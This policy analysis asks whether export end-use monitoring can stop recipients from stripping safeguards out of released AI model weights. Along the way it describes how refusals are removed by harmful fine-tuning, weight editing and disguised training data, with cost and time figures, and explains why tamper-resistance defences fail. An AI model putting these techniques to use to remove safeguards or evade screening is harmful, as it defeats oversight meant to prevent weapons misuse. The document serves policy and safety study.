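# Can end-use monitoring stop downstream modification of released AI models?

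## End-use monitoring and the kinds of AI model release

End-use monitoring is how an exporting state tries to make sure that foreign buyers use weapons and other sensitive goods as agreed. Officials vet the buyer, obtain a promise about use and resale, visit after delivery and penalise breaches. Governments developed these tools for physical goods such as missiles, night-vision goggles and electronic components, but some AI models now raise similar worries about misuse. Could end-use monitoring stop the recipient of an AI model from altering it so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests?

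A developer can test a model before release and train it to refuse, say, requests for help with acquiring chemical weapons, but anyone who holds a copy can continue training it afterwards. The developer's tests then don't cover the version the holder uses. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) uses the term "downstream developer" for anyone who modifies another actor's model. They warn that such changes can make rules on the original developer ineffective. The added risk can also be unintended, as when a company improves a model for a legitimate purpose and also makes it more useful for a harmful one.

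*Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) describes two government moves from October 2026. China's commerce ministry proposed requiring companies to get approval before sharing frontier AI models abroad, with automatic approval for open-source technologies. The US Department of Homeland Security issued an order restricting the Chinese developer DeepSeek and its models in federal civilian procurement. Brand and Lambert add that it is unclear how the order applies to models others have made by retraining DeepSeek's.

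### Weights, safeguards and derivative models

An AI model, apart from the software around it, is a very large file of numbers called model weights. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model's outputs are good enough. SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes the weights as essentially the "knowledge" of the model. A large model has hundreds of billions of them or more. Anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model without further help from the developer.

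Developers add safeguards in two places. Some safeguards are in the model's weights, because the developer trains the model to refuse certain requests. The numbers that produce these refusals are mixed in with the numbers that produce everything else. Other safeguards are filters, separate programs that screen what users type and what the model answers. A person who runs the model on their own machine can leave the filters out, and removing the trained refusals takes only a little more work.

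That work is usually fine-tuning, a common technique in which a finished model is trained further on a small amount of data. A hospital might fine-tune a model on its own style of medical notes. The same procedure, with different examples, can teach a model to stop refusing requests, often cheaply. Either result is a derivative model, one made by altering another model's weights.

Most derivative models are ordinary products. The People's Daily article *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026) gives the example of SEA-LION V4, a model for Southeast Asian languages released in Singapore in late 2025 and built on Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The display manufacturer BOE also used Chinese open models as the base for a system that helps run its factories. A supplier who wants to stop the removal of safeguards will rarely want to stop modification in general, but harmless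 and harmful projects both begin with a copy of the weights and a training run.

### Three ways to supply a model

How much a supplier can do about modification depends heavily on how it releases the model. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, did this in November 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) describes as the largest open-source model in the world by number of parameters. Hadley (2026) points out in *Guardrails Under Test* that people can run, adapt and redistribute such a file, and nobody can recall it. People's Daily cites figures from China's industry ministry showing more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models. The number of people who hold copies can't be read from this total, since one user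 may download a model many times and may also pass on copies that aren't counted.

Licensed weights go only to named recipients, under a contract or a government licence. Cohere, a Canadian developer, is a likely example. Its *Sovereign AI in Germany* advertises private deployments on a customer's own premises or in an isolated part of a cloud. The supplier knows the customer and can write conditions into the contract, but somebody else controls the machines that run the model. The US government has considered requiring such arrangements. *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, part of a 2024 report by NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, listed licensing requirements for firms that receive weights among its policy options. It also discussed structured access, in which rules determine who may run a model, fine-tune it or build it into other products, and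 staged release, in which access widens as the developer learns more about the risks.

Named recipients may have good reasons to modify a model in private. Mitchell (2026), in *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies*, reports on a product that lets US government agencies train NVIDIA's Nemotron models on their own data, inside computer systems separated from unsecured networks, and keep the resulting weights. Nemotron is an open model, so this is not strictly a case of licensed weights, but it shows what a security-conscious customer will ask for, and a supplier would have trouble monitoring any of it.

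With hosted access, the weights stay on the supplier's computers, and customers send requests and receive answers. Most users reach Anthropic's and OpenAI's leading models this way. Hadley notes that the developer of a closed model can still change, limit or withdraw it, and can see who uses it and for what. A supplier may also offer fine-tuning, but it runs the training on its own machines, where it can inspect the data and refuse the job.

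Some arrangements fall between these types. In December 2026 Amazon Web Services began to offer Anthropic and OpenAI models inside customers' own data centres, according to Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026). Customers still use the models through Amazon Bedrock, a service that Amazon manages. Whether this counts as licensed weights or hosted access depends more on whether the customer can read and copy the weights file than on where the hardware is.

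### The chain of monitoring

Three US departments share end-use monitoring, divided by type of sale. The State Department's Blue Lantern programme monitors arms that American companies sell abroad under licence. The department authorised $226.8 billion of these sales in fiscal 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Transfer of Defense Articles* (2026). The Defense Department's Golden Sentry programme covers arms that the US government itself transfers to other governments. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) monitors dual-use goods, meaning items with both civilian and military uses. BIS also covers software and technology, according to the International Trade Administration's *U.S. Export Controls*, so its experience is probably the closest to the case of AI models.

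None of these programmes guarantees compliance. The Arms Export Control Act, which mandates both Blue Lantern and Golden Sentry, requires monitoring that gives, so far as practicable, "reasonable assurance" that recipients are complying. That standard is also fair for AI models.

End-use monitoring involves, in sequence, vetting the buyer, obtaining an undertaking, delivering the item, inspecting it, and tracing and punishing violations. Vetting is largely desk work. The State Department compares the names on applications with a watch list of about 295,000 entities, according to *defense export checks find compliance improvements*, a summary of the department's fiscal 2025 report by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. A match can lead to a pre-licence check, in which officials verify that the buyer is genuine and the proposed deal legitimate. Few applications get that far. The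 Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 lists 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries, of which only 54 were pre-licence checks. The bureau processed roughly 30,500 licence applications in calendar 2025.

Next, the recipient government gives an undertaking. The Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA), which manages Golden Sentry, sets out the standard terms in its manual. Under DSCA's *End Use Monitoring*, the recipient must agree to use what it receives only for the intended purpose, to protect it about as well as the United States would, and to let American officials observe how it uses the equipment. It must also accept a retransfer clause, which bars it from passing the goods to anyone else without prior written consent.

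US officials normally have to inspect and certify a storage site before the most sensitive arms can be delivered there. DSCA also receives the weapons' serial numbers before shipment, and these become the baseline for all later monitoring.

Under Golden Sentry, officials check on items after delivery at two levels. Under routine monitoring, US military staff in the recipient country must record at least one observation every quarter, which they can make in the course of other duties. Enhanced monitoring applies to a shorter list of items and involves an assessment of the storage site and a yearly inventory by serial number. DSCA reserves it for items whose diversion would do particular harm, such as portable anti-aircraft missiles that a terrorist group could carry and hide.

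BIS works from individual transactions. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) describes the procedure. A specialist uses trade records, licences and intelligence reports to identify risky shipments, then notifies the foreign government or the company that a check is coming. An officer visits the site, tries to confirm that the goods are there and that the buyer is using them as intended, and recommends one of three ratings. "Favorable" means the buyer is complying, "unfavorable" means there are signs of a breach, and "unverified" means the officer could not complete the check, perhaps because the company refused access or nobody could find it.

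Tracing links an item found in the wrong place to the sale it came from. Tracing a weapon relies mainly on its serial number, which works only if someone recorded the number at the start and it is still legible.

Penalties range from closer scrutiny to a ban on further transfers. After an unfavourable check, BIS specialists are supposed to put the parties on an internal watch list and open an investigative lead. A company that the bureau cannot verify may end up on its public Unverified List, or on the Entity List of parties subject to trade restrictions. For arms, the penalty can apply to a whole government. GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, explains that a recipient in substantial violation of its agreement becomes ineligible for further transfers. The ban lasts until the president determines that the violation has stopped and has satisfactory assurances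 that it will not happen again.

### What the chain relies on

No statute lists the conditions under which all this can work, but the steps take at least four things for granted.

End-use monitoring depends partly on the supplier knowing who the recipients are. A licence application names a buyer, a watch list contains names, and an inspector needs an address to visit. Contracts for licensed weights or hosted access also identify recipients. A public download page need not record who they are, and even when it does, the record covers only the people who downloaded their copy from that page.

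The supplier also has to be able to count the item. An inventory by serial number is informative because a missile that has been moved is no longer on the shelf. GAO mentions an official who discovered the loss of some night-vision devices this way. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so an inventory of model weights would have to count something else, such as existing copies or the machines permitted to run them.

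End-use monitoring also depends on misuse leaving visible evidence. Officials who inspect missile containers look for broken seals, and the GAO report describes an official who noticed markings on American-supplied vehicles which suggested that the recipient had passed them to an unauthorised unit. Even with weapons, some misuse is harder to detect. A missing rifle is easier to notice than one that its rightful owner has fired at the wrong people, and GAO found in 2022 that the Defense Department had not designed its monitoring to identify use for unauthorised purposes. Removing a model's safeguards is more like misusing a rifle than losing one, since the file can stay where the licence requires it to be. SIPRI points out that software transfers are also much less visible to export authorities than shipments of goods, so enforcement depends on special methods such as audits with digital forensics.

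Finally, the recipient must still need something from the supplier. An air force that flies American aircraft needs spare parts, munitions and training for decades, so the threat to withhold them helps enforce the original promise long after delivery. Model weights do not wear out, and a holder can use them without maintenance from the developer. The holder may still want the next version, technical support, or more of the chips that the model runs on.

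## How safeguards are removed from model weights, and what it costs

Late in training, developers usually teach a model to refuse certain requests. In the first and by far the longest stage, pretraining, the model learns from an enormous body of text, which may well include virology papers and discussions of hacking. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining and that this knowledge is hard to remove afterwards. Refusal training changes how the model responds to certain requests but leaves most of that knowledge in place.

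Jain and colleagues (2023) described what fine-tuning typically adds as a "wrapper", a minimal change that leaves the underlying abilities in place, so a little more training can revive them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes this description and tries instead to keep unwanted knowledge out of the model in the first place. In a blog post also called *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI, a research group that took part in the study, argues that suppressing knowledge a model has already learned is a plausible safeguard only where people use the model through interfaces that the developer monitors.

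The best-studied way to undo refusals is to fine-tune the model on harmful data, meaning examples in which it complies with requests it used to refuse. It then begins to comply with other such requests too. Someone who has the file can also edit the weights directly. Refusal appears inside many models as a fairly recognisable pattern of activity, and editing the weights can suppress that pattern without retraining the model on harmful answers. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of altered models on public websites, found both techniques in wide use.

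Concordia AI and Z.AI (2026) warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that fine-tuning on ordinary, widely used data can also erode a model's safeguards accidentally. Z.AI is a Chinese developer that publishes the weights of its own models, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem. Accidental loss is a problem for any supplier that relies on a customer's promise not to remove safeguards. A hospital that fine-tunes a licensed model on its medical notes might weaken the model's refusals and sincerely report that it had left the safeguards alone.

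### Examples, money and time

The best-known figure for the cost of removing safeguards is several years old. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), Qi and colleagues undid GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, using as few as ten specially written examples and spending less than $0.20 in fees. They demonstrated the same weakness in Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta.

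Both models are obsolete, but later reports give figures of a similar order. According to Gomes, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found in 2025 that safeguards could be removed in minutes with a few dozen examples. For direct editing, *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) reports that an automated search on a single data-centre chip took a median of 18 or 81 minutes, depending on the method. The models had 22 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights).

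Skill used to be a bigger obstacle than money. Until late 2025, according to 10a Labs, removing a model's refusals required a working knowledge of its internal structure. A free program then automated most of the work.

These figures come from small and medium-sized models. Concordia AI and Z.AI point out that just running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. This is especially relevant to a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro. But it offers limited protection, because the safeguards have to be removed only once. Concordia AI and Z.AI also note that a professional team can strip the safeguards from a model and publish the result, which people with no special skills can then download.

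Some open-weight models have few refusals to remove. *CyberDualEval* (2026) reports a test of ten models on risky cybersecurity tasks, divided into 1,290 phases. Five of the seven closed models refused every request to demonstrate or exploit a software flaw, including 157 requests for demonstrations that the researchers rated as lower risk. The closed models were arguably too cautious. Among the three open-weight models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash refused five times, MiMo V2.6 Pro refused ten times and Z.AI's GLM 5.3 never refused. A promise not to remove safeguards would add little protection if the model already complies with nearly every request in the field that worries the supplier.

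### Altered models in public circulation

Anyone who wants a model without refusals can probably find one ready-made. On Hugging Face, the main public website for sharing models, 10a Labs identified 3,471 original models whose makers had deliberately removed safeguards, and 8,164 repackaged copies. All were published between January 2024 and early March 2026. Repackaging mostly means compressing a model so that it runs on ordinary computers.

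To make the count, 10a Labs searched the site for 55 terms, including some in Chinese and Japanese, and went through everything published by 15 prolific accounts. This produced 17,727 candidates. GPT-5 then sorted them into originals, copies and other categories, and rejected about 30 per cent as false hits.

10a Labs did not check GPT-5's decisions against human judgement or measure how often they were wrong. The figures also count pages on the site, so the same weights may appear more than once. But the search relied heavily on how people label their models, and it left out other download sites and all private copies. The total could therefore overstate or understate the number of public models. It does not show how many organisations have altered a model and kept it private, which is the case that matters most for licensed weights.

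*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 such models among more than 700,000 on the same site. According to 10a Labs, the researchers started from a small set of known examples and used machine learning to find others through the links between models. The two studies' totals aren't directly comparable because they cover different periods and classify models differently, but both are in the thousands. The models in the 2025 study averaged 15,461 downloads each, and Hugging Face had flagged only about 17 per cent of them under its content policy.

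Removal is not always complete. 10a Labs cites work by Sokhansanj, also from 2025, in which altered models complied with 74.1 per cent of unsafe requests. About 41 per cent of the entries that 10a Labs found are also small models, with between three and eight billion parameters. Models of this size can run on a good laptop and are far smaller than the most capable systems.

People published about 89 new altered models a month in the 22 months before the automated program appeared, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months afterwards. Taking models down does not help much once others have copied them. One account responsible for 936 repackaged models has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs reports that copies of those models remain elsewhere. Three accounts are responsible for 52 per cent of the repackaging, so pressure on a few repackagers would probably achieve more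 than pursuing the thousand or so people who alter models.

### Training that anticipates alteration

A supplier who cannot monitor the recipient might instead try to build a model that is hard to alter. Researchers call this tamper resistance and have proposed dozens of ways to achieve it. In one approach, developers repeatedly simulate fine-tuning on harmful data while training the model, and adjust the weights so that the simulated attack achieves less. Another approach, called circuit breaking, trains the model so that its internal processing is scrambled for dangerous material but works normally for harmless material.

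The inventors of such defences often report that they survive fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. Other researchers have broken them much more easily. Casper and colleagues reviewed these outside tests and found that the best defences lasted only several hundred steps of fine-tuning, where a step is one round of adjustment to the weights. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make the process onerous. They doubt developers can do even that, since thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

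The disagreement comes partly from differences in how people test. Fine-tuning has many settings, such as how strongly each step changes the weights, and a defence that holds under one combination may fail under another. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) therefore tried to search these settings equally thoroughly for every model. They applied nine types of alteration to each of 21 open-weight models of up to eight billion parameters, including five versions of Llama 3 with a published defence built in. Two of the alterations were harmless fine-tuning of the sort a business might do, six used harmful training data in various forms, and one left the weights alone but interfered with the model's internal signals while it ran.

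For each combination of model and attack, the researchers made 40 attempts with different settings and kept the most harmful result. They scored harmfulness with StrongREJECT, a test that rates answers to dangerous requests from 0 to 1 based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. To ensure the altered model stayed useful, they discarded any attempt that lowered its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by more than a tenth.

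This second requirement matters because some attacks severely damage the model's abilities. Without it, one model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell from 59 to 18 per cent, even though the model appeared very harmful on the other test. A model that agrees to every request but gets most of them wrong is probably not much use to a weapons programme.

Even with the requirement in place, every one of the 21 models scored above 0.74 for harmfulness after the most effective attack on it. Undefended models with seven or eight billion parameters scored between 0.86 and 0.90. Harmless fine-tuning also raised the scores, but by less, which supports the warning about accidental loss of safeguards. In a smaller trial of two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, the highest scores were 0.88 and 0.93. Larger models may be more expensive to alter, but these results show no sign that their refusals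 are harder to remove.

Of the five defended versions of Llama 3, the one that resisted attacks best used TAR, a method that simulates attacks during training. It lowered the worst score by 0.12 compared with the undefended model. But even before any attack, it scored only about 18 per cent on MMLU-Pro, compared with roughly 45 per cent for the original, and few customers would accept such a product.

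Hossain and colleagues also built seven defences into three models, with similarly poor results. They then tried a much weaker attack, with 64 steps and 2 per cent harmful data, and tuned two of the defences to resist it. One of these cut the harmfulness score of a Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a full-strength attack, neither brought the score below 0.82. This suggests that such defences might help against accidents and weak attempts, where harmful data is a small part of the mix, though they would not stop a recipient who had decided to remove the refusals.

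A more recent idea is to deceive the attacker. *Fool's Gold* (2026) reports some gains from such a defence, but they were measured by an automated judge that a human expert often disagreed with. Correcting for the judge's errors cut the gains by about half. Some of the defended models also did worse on legitimate biology questions. The approach may improve, but for now these results give little reason to revise the assessment in the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), which called technical protections for open-weight models "immature".

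### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Removing a model's refusals will not reveal dangerous knowledge that the model never learned. O'Brien and colleagues tested this idea on knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word). Some learned from an ordinary collection of documents, and others from a version without the worrying biology.

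The filter was fairly crude. It flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. In the stricter version, the researchers dropped everything flagged, a little over 8 per cent of the pretraining documents. In the milder version, they used a second program to review the flagged documents for the final stage of training and put back those that looked harmless. The two-stage filter needed less than 1 per cent as much computation as training.

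O'Brien and colleagues tested what the models had learned with multiple-choice questions about harmless biology closely related to the dangerous kind. They had to discard many of the questions because always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent. In a more demanding format, where the model could not compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance, though they did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of other subjects.

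O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance. The researchers put this amount of fine-tuning at more than ten times what defences added after pretraining could withstand. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia articles did not restore the knowledge, although it quickly defeated circuit breaking.

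This is the most encouraging result for suppliers who want to hand over weights, but the whole 10,000-step attack took only about 17 hours on two data-centre chips. O'Brien and colleagues call it "not a very large amount" and note that anyone equipped to run 100 steps could run thousands more at very little extra cost.

They think that good training data may be harder to get than computing power. Their attack used a ready-made collection of 24,453 documents, part of a package of data and tests that had cost its creators more than $200,000. Truly dangerous text would presumably be harder to assemble and would require experts. That could be a serious obstacle for a small group of amateurs, but less so for a state laboratory that already employs the experts, and states are among the recipients that export controls are meant to guard against.

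A simpler way around the filter is to supply the missing information with the question. The filtered models answered well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the documents. It is unclear how much this matters in practice. A person who can find the right documents may need the model less, and Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of whether a large model without background knowledge handles such documents as well as one that has it.

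Filtering also does not help with every kind of misuse. It seems to work for precise scientific knowledge that appears in a small share of documents. Models trained on text without toxic or generally harmful content have not been consistently harder to modify for misuse. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that this is because agreeing to a harmful request requires no special knowledge, which fits the results so far. Cybersecurity may be a particularly difficult case, since attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge, and a model without it would be of little use to either.

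Other studies of data filtering report mixed results. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that removing individual tokens works better than removing whole documents, that the method becomes more effective as models grow, and that it resists hostile fine-tuning. The study used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and it concluded that filtering should not be the only safeguard. Casper and colleagues, however, cite a finding that one form of filtering was ineffective in gpt-oss, the open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025. They suspect that effectiveness depends heavily on the details of the filtering, which companies rarely publish.

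For models that work with biological sequences instead of ordinary text, filtering the training data is already the usual safeguard. The developers of one such model, Evo 2, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that the durability of this safeguard had not been tested in models of this type, and sets out to measure it by the computation needed to recover the lost ability. For a supplier deciding whether to license a model, this measure would be more useful than a count of steps, because steps can vary greatly in the computation they require.

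A supplier can also test before release what an altered copy could do. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this by fine-tuning gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The resulting model was still weaker than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below its threshold for high risk in both areas. These findings contributed to the decision to publish the weights. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release. The test does not prevent alteration, but it measures the relevant risk, since a supplier should expect that some recipients will use the model without its refusals.

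### Fine-tuning on the supplier's own computers

Gomes objects that restrictions on open weights are misdirected because hosted models have the same weakness. The early experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo supports this, since Qi and colleagues removed the model's safeguards by fine-tuning it without having its weights. If fine-tuning itself is the problem, withholding the weights would seem to solve little.

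Gomes is right about the technical weakness. Providers screen the data that customers submit, but customers can disguise it. Hossain and colleagues describe published attacks that mix a small proportion of harmful data into an innocent set, or that hide the harmful behaviour so that it appears only under certain conditions. Casper and colleagues list detecting such disguises reliably as an open technical problem.

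The supplier is still in a far better position than one whose model someone has downloaded. It has the customer's account details, the training data and the altered model, so it can test whether the model still refuses harmful requests before letting the customer use it. It can then monitor the customer's requests and close the account if they look dangerous. Each of these checks can fail, but the customer has to get past all of them. Someone with a downloaded copy has no reason to disguise anything, so Hossain and colleagues tested open weights with versions of the disguised attacks in which all of the training data was harmful.

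A supplier that hosts its model also has more defences to choose from. Some methods adjust the fine-tuning process to preserve the model's refusals, and others repair the model afterwards. Hossain and colleagues point out that both require control over the fine-tuning, which the supplier of a downloaded model has given up. That supplier can rely only on defences built in before release, which performed very badly in their tests.

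Mistakes in hosted models are also easier to correct. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with the larger version of gpt-oss, which OpenAI could not recall even though people were downloading it more than three million times a month.

After an open-weight release, the developer mostly has to rely on indirect evidence of how the model is modified and used. Concordia AI and Z.AI suggest looking at altered versions that people share publicly and at misuse of comparable hosted models, which may resemble the misuse the developer can't see. They acknowledge that this still leaves gaps in what the developer can observe.

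Licensed weights fall between these cases, but on this point they are closer to an open release. Even with a named customer and a contract, the supplier sees neither the customer's training data nor the resulting model, unless it delivers the weights in a sealed form that the customer can run but not read.

### What an inspector would face

A customer may need only a few dozen examples, which would fit in a short document, and an hour or two on a chip bought to run the model anyway, to alter a model. An inspector from a licensing authority might therefore see no unusual purchase or delivery, and the computing power involved is tiny compared with what it took to train the model. European rules have a similar gap. Gomes observes that the European Commission's guidelines place new obligations on someone who modifies a general-purpose model only if the change is significant, and that removing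 refusals takes too little computation to count.

The modification is also hard to detect from outside. An altered weights file can have the same size and format as the original, and the TamperBench results show that the model can answer ordinary questions about as well as before. The difference appears when someone asks for help that the original would have refused. An inspector could test for this, but only on the copy the customer chose to provide, and the customer may well have kept an unaltered copy to show inspectors.

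## When export law applies to model weights

Officials can enforce conditions on use only if the recipient was obliged to accept them. For dual-use goods, that obligation usually comes from an export licence, which an exporter needs only when the law controls the item, the buyer or the intended use. Model weights do not fit these categories well, and once a developer has published them, they generally fall outside export law.

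### Lists, tests and catch-all controls

Governments control most sensitive exports through lists. Each entry describes a product by its technical characteristics, and anyone who wants to export a matching product must apply for a licence. According to SIPRI, entries on dual-use lists also have subcategories for related software and technology, while military lists have separate entries for both. Model weights could count as either software or technology. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that agrees common control lists, defines technology as "specific information necessary for the development, production or use of a product". The definition's examples include models, alongside blueprints and formulae, but the word "models" is weak evidence that it covers weights. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), points out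 that the American definition has included the word since at least 1996, when it can't have meant AI models.

A model that no control-list entry describes may still be controlled because of its connection with a listed product. For software, the test is whether the developer "specially designed or modified" it for the development, production or use of that product. Technology has to be "required" for reaching or exceeding the performance that makes the product sensitive. A model trained to steer a particular type of missile would probably meet one of these tests. A general chatbot that can answer questions about missiles probably wouldn't, since its developer had no particular product in mind. States differ in how strictly they read the tests.

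SIPRI suggests that exporters look for signs of purpose at each stage of a model's development. Basic learning algorithms have so many uses that they would rarely be "required" for any particular one. Training data is a better sign of purpose because people select and label it with a goal in mind. Many arms manufacturers prepare their own, which makes their models fairly easy to classify. General-purpose models are much harder to classify, and SIPRI warns that controlling all of them would seriously disrupt AI development and trade.

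Catch-all controls cover unlisted items when an export is destined for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, for the missiles that deliver them, or for military use in a country under a United Nations arms embargo. They depend on the item's use and not its specifications, so they could apply to AI models, but only if someone knows or suspects the use at the time of the transfer. A laboratory that planned to strip a model's safeguards for weapons work would be unlikely to tell the supplier, and a customer with innocent plans can change them later without importing anything new.

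### The exemption for published material

Export rules generally exempt information in the public domain, basic scientific research and software on unrestricted sale to the public. In the United States, the Export Administration Regulations, the Commerce Department's rules for dual-use items, exempt "published" software and technology, meaning anything publicly available without restrictions on its further dissemination. Posting it on a public website is enough. According to Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, such exemptions are usually justified on the grounds that controls on widely available information would be futile and would restrict legitimate research and public debate. The State Department's rules for military technology have a narrower exemption, limited to certain channels such as bookshops and public libraries.

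Weights that anyone can download and pass on fit the Commerce Department's definition of "published" well. Published software isn't "subject to" the export regulations, so the developer needs no licence, the recipient gives no undertaking, and officials have no conditions to monitor. US catch-all controls don't fill this gap, at least where they cover only items subject to the regulations.

A government could not easily keep the exemption and add monitoring to it. The exemption applies only if further dissemination is unrestricted, and a retransfer clause restricts it. A developer that made every downloader promise not to share the file would arguably no longer be publishing it. A Just Security article on software export bans similarly argues that if open models needed export licences, developers would have to check their users' identities, "destroying the core of open access".

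Licensed weights don't qualify for the exemption because the supplier gives them only to named recipients. If the law did list model weights, a company might need a licence to send them to one carefully vetted hospital abroad, but would not need one to release equivalent weights to everyone. This would give companies an odd incentive to release weights openly.

### Entry 4E091

The United States has tried only once to control model weights in general. In January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule dealt mainly with chips but also created a control-list entry for weights, 4E091. *The Parting Blow*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, describes the rule's terms.

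The entry covered the weights of any model trained with at least 10^26 mathematical operations, counting both pretraining and later training. Exporters would have needed a licence for every destination. The bureau would normally have approved applications for a group of close partners, such as Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, and for companies headquartered there, and refused the rest. Many companies from the partner countries could also have used an exception to avoid applying for individual licences.

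Published weights stayed outside the entry, as did two other groups of models. One was closed models trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published model. The effective threshold was therefore 10^26 operations or the amount used to train that published model, whichever was higher. If a developer anywhere had published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, every closed model below that figure would have been exempt. The exclusion was reasonable, since there is little point in controlling a model weaker than one anyone can download, but it let a foreign developer loosen American controls by publishing a large model.

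The exclusion also applied to derivative models made from published weights, unless the additional training exceeded a limit set at the higher of 2.5 × 10^25 operations and a quarter of the operations used to train the most advanced open model. Removing safeguards takes far less. In the longest attack that O'Brien and colleagues made on their filtered models, they fine-tuned 6.9 billion parameters on about 300 million tokens. By the common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, that took about 1.2 × 10^19 operations, or roughly one two-millionth of the limit. The same attack on a model a hundred times larger would still have fallen short of the limit by a factor of about 20,000. The rule's drafters were evidently concerned with people who used an open model as a starting point for a much more capable one.

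The entry relied on a foreign direct product rule, which extends American jurisdiction to things made abroad with controlled American technology. Weights above the threshold came under the regulations if a developer produced them in a foreign data centre that used certain controlled chips or computers. An Indian company that trained such a model in India could have needed American permission to send the weights to Brazil.

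The rule also kept these foreign-made weights under control after fine-tuning or other further training, and after quantisation, which compresses a model by storing its numbers less precisely. This was probably the most useful provision in the entry for monitoring, because a recipient couldn't retrain a model slightly and claim to have a new, uncontrolled one. But the provision did not forbid fine-tuning. The entry regulated who could receive weights and where, so a ban on removing safeguards would presumably have needed a separate licence condition.

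If a customer headquartered outside the partner countries wanted a cloud company's help training a model above the threshold, the bureau also expected the cloud company to ask whether the customer meant to export the weights. If so, the cloud company had to apply for the licence or tell the customer to get one.

On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply with the new licence requirements, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Bureau of Industry and Security rule scheduled for publication on 19 November 2026, formally removed it and noted that the bureau had never enforced it. The rest of the new rule concerns chips and the computing power that data centres sell to foreign companies. Because the old rule was never enforced, there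 is no record of how exporters would have behaved under 4E091, or of whether officials could have noticed an unlicensed transfer of weights.

### The directive on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter signed by the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, about its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, both of which were hosted. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

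The order took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

The government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports the government's case as put by David Sacks, a former White House AI official. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had shown how to get around Fable's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Press reports identified the partner as Amazon.

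Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives a much milder account. The technique was essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without it. Anthropic also doubted that any developer could make a model perfectly resistant to such methods. The company argued that developers would essentially have to stop releasing new models if one narrow bypass were enough to force a withdrawal.

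Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company, usually in confidence, that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Such a letter avoids the public consultation that a new regulation would require. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department had used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but never so broadly.

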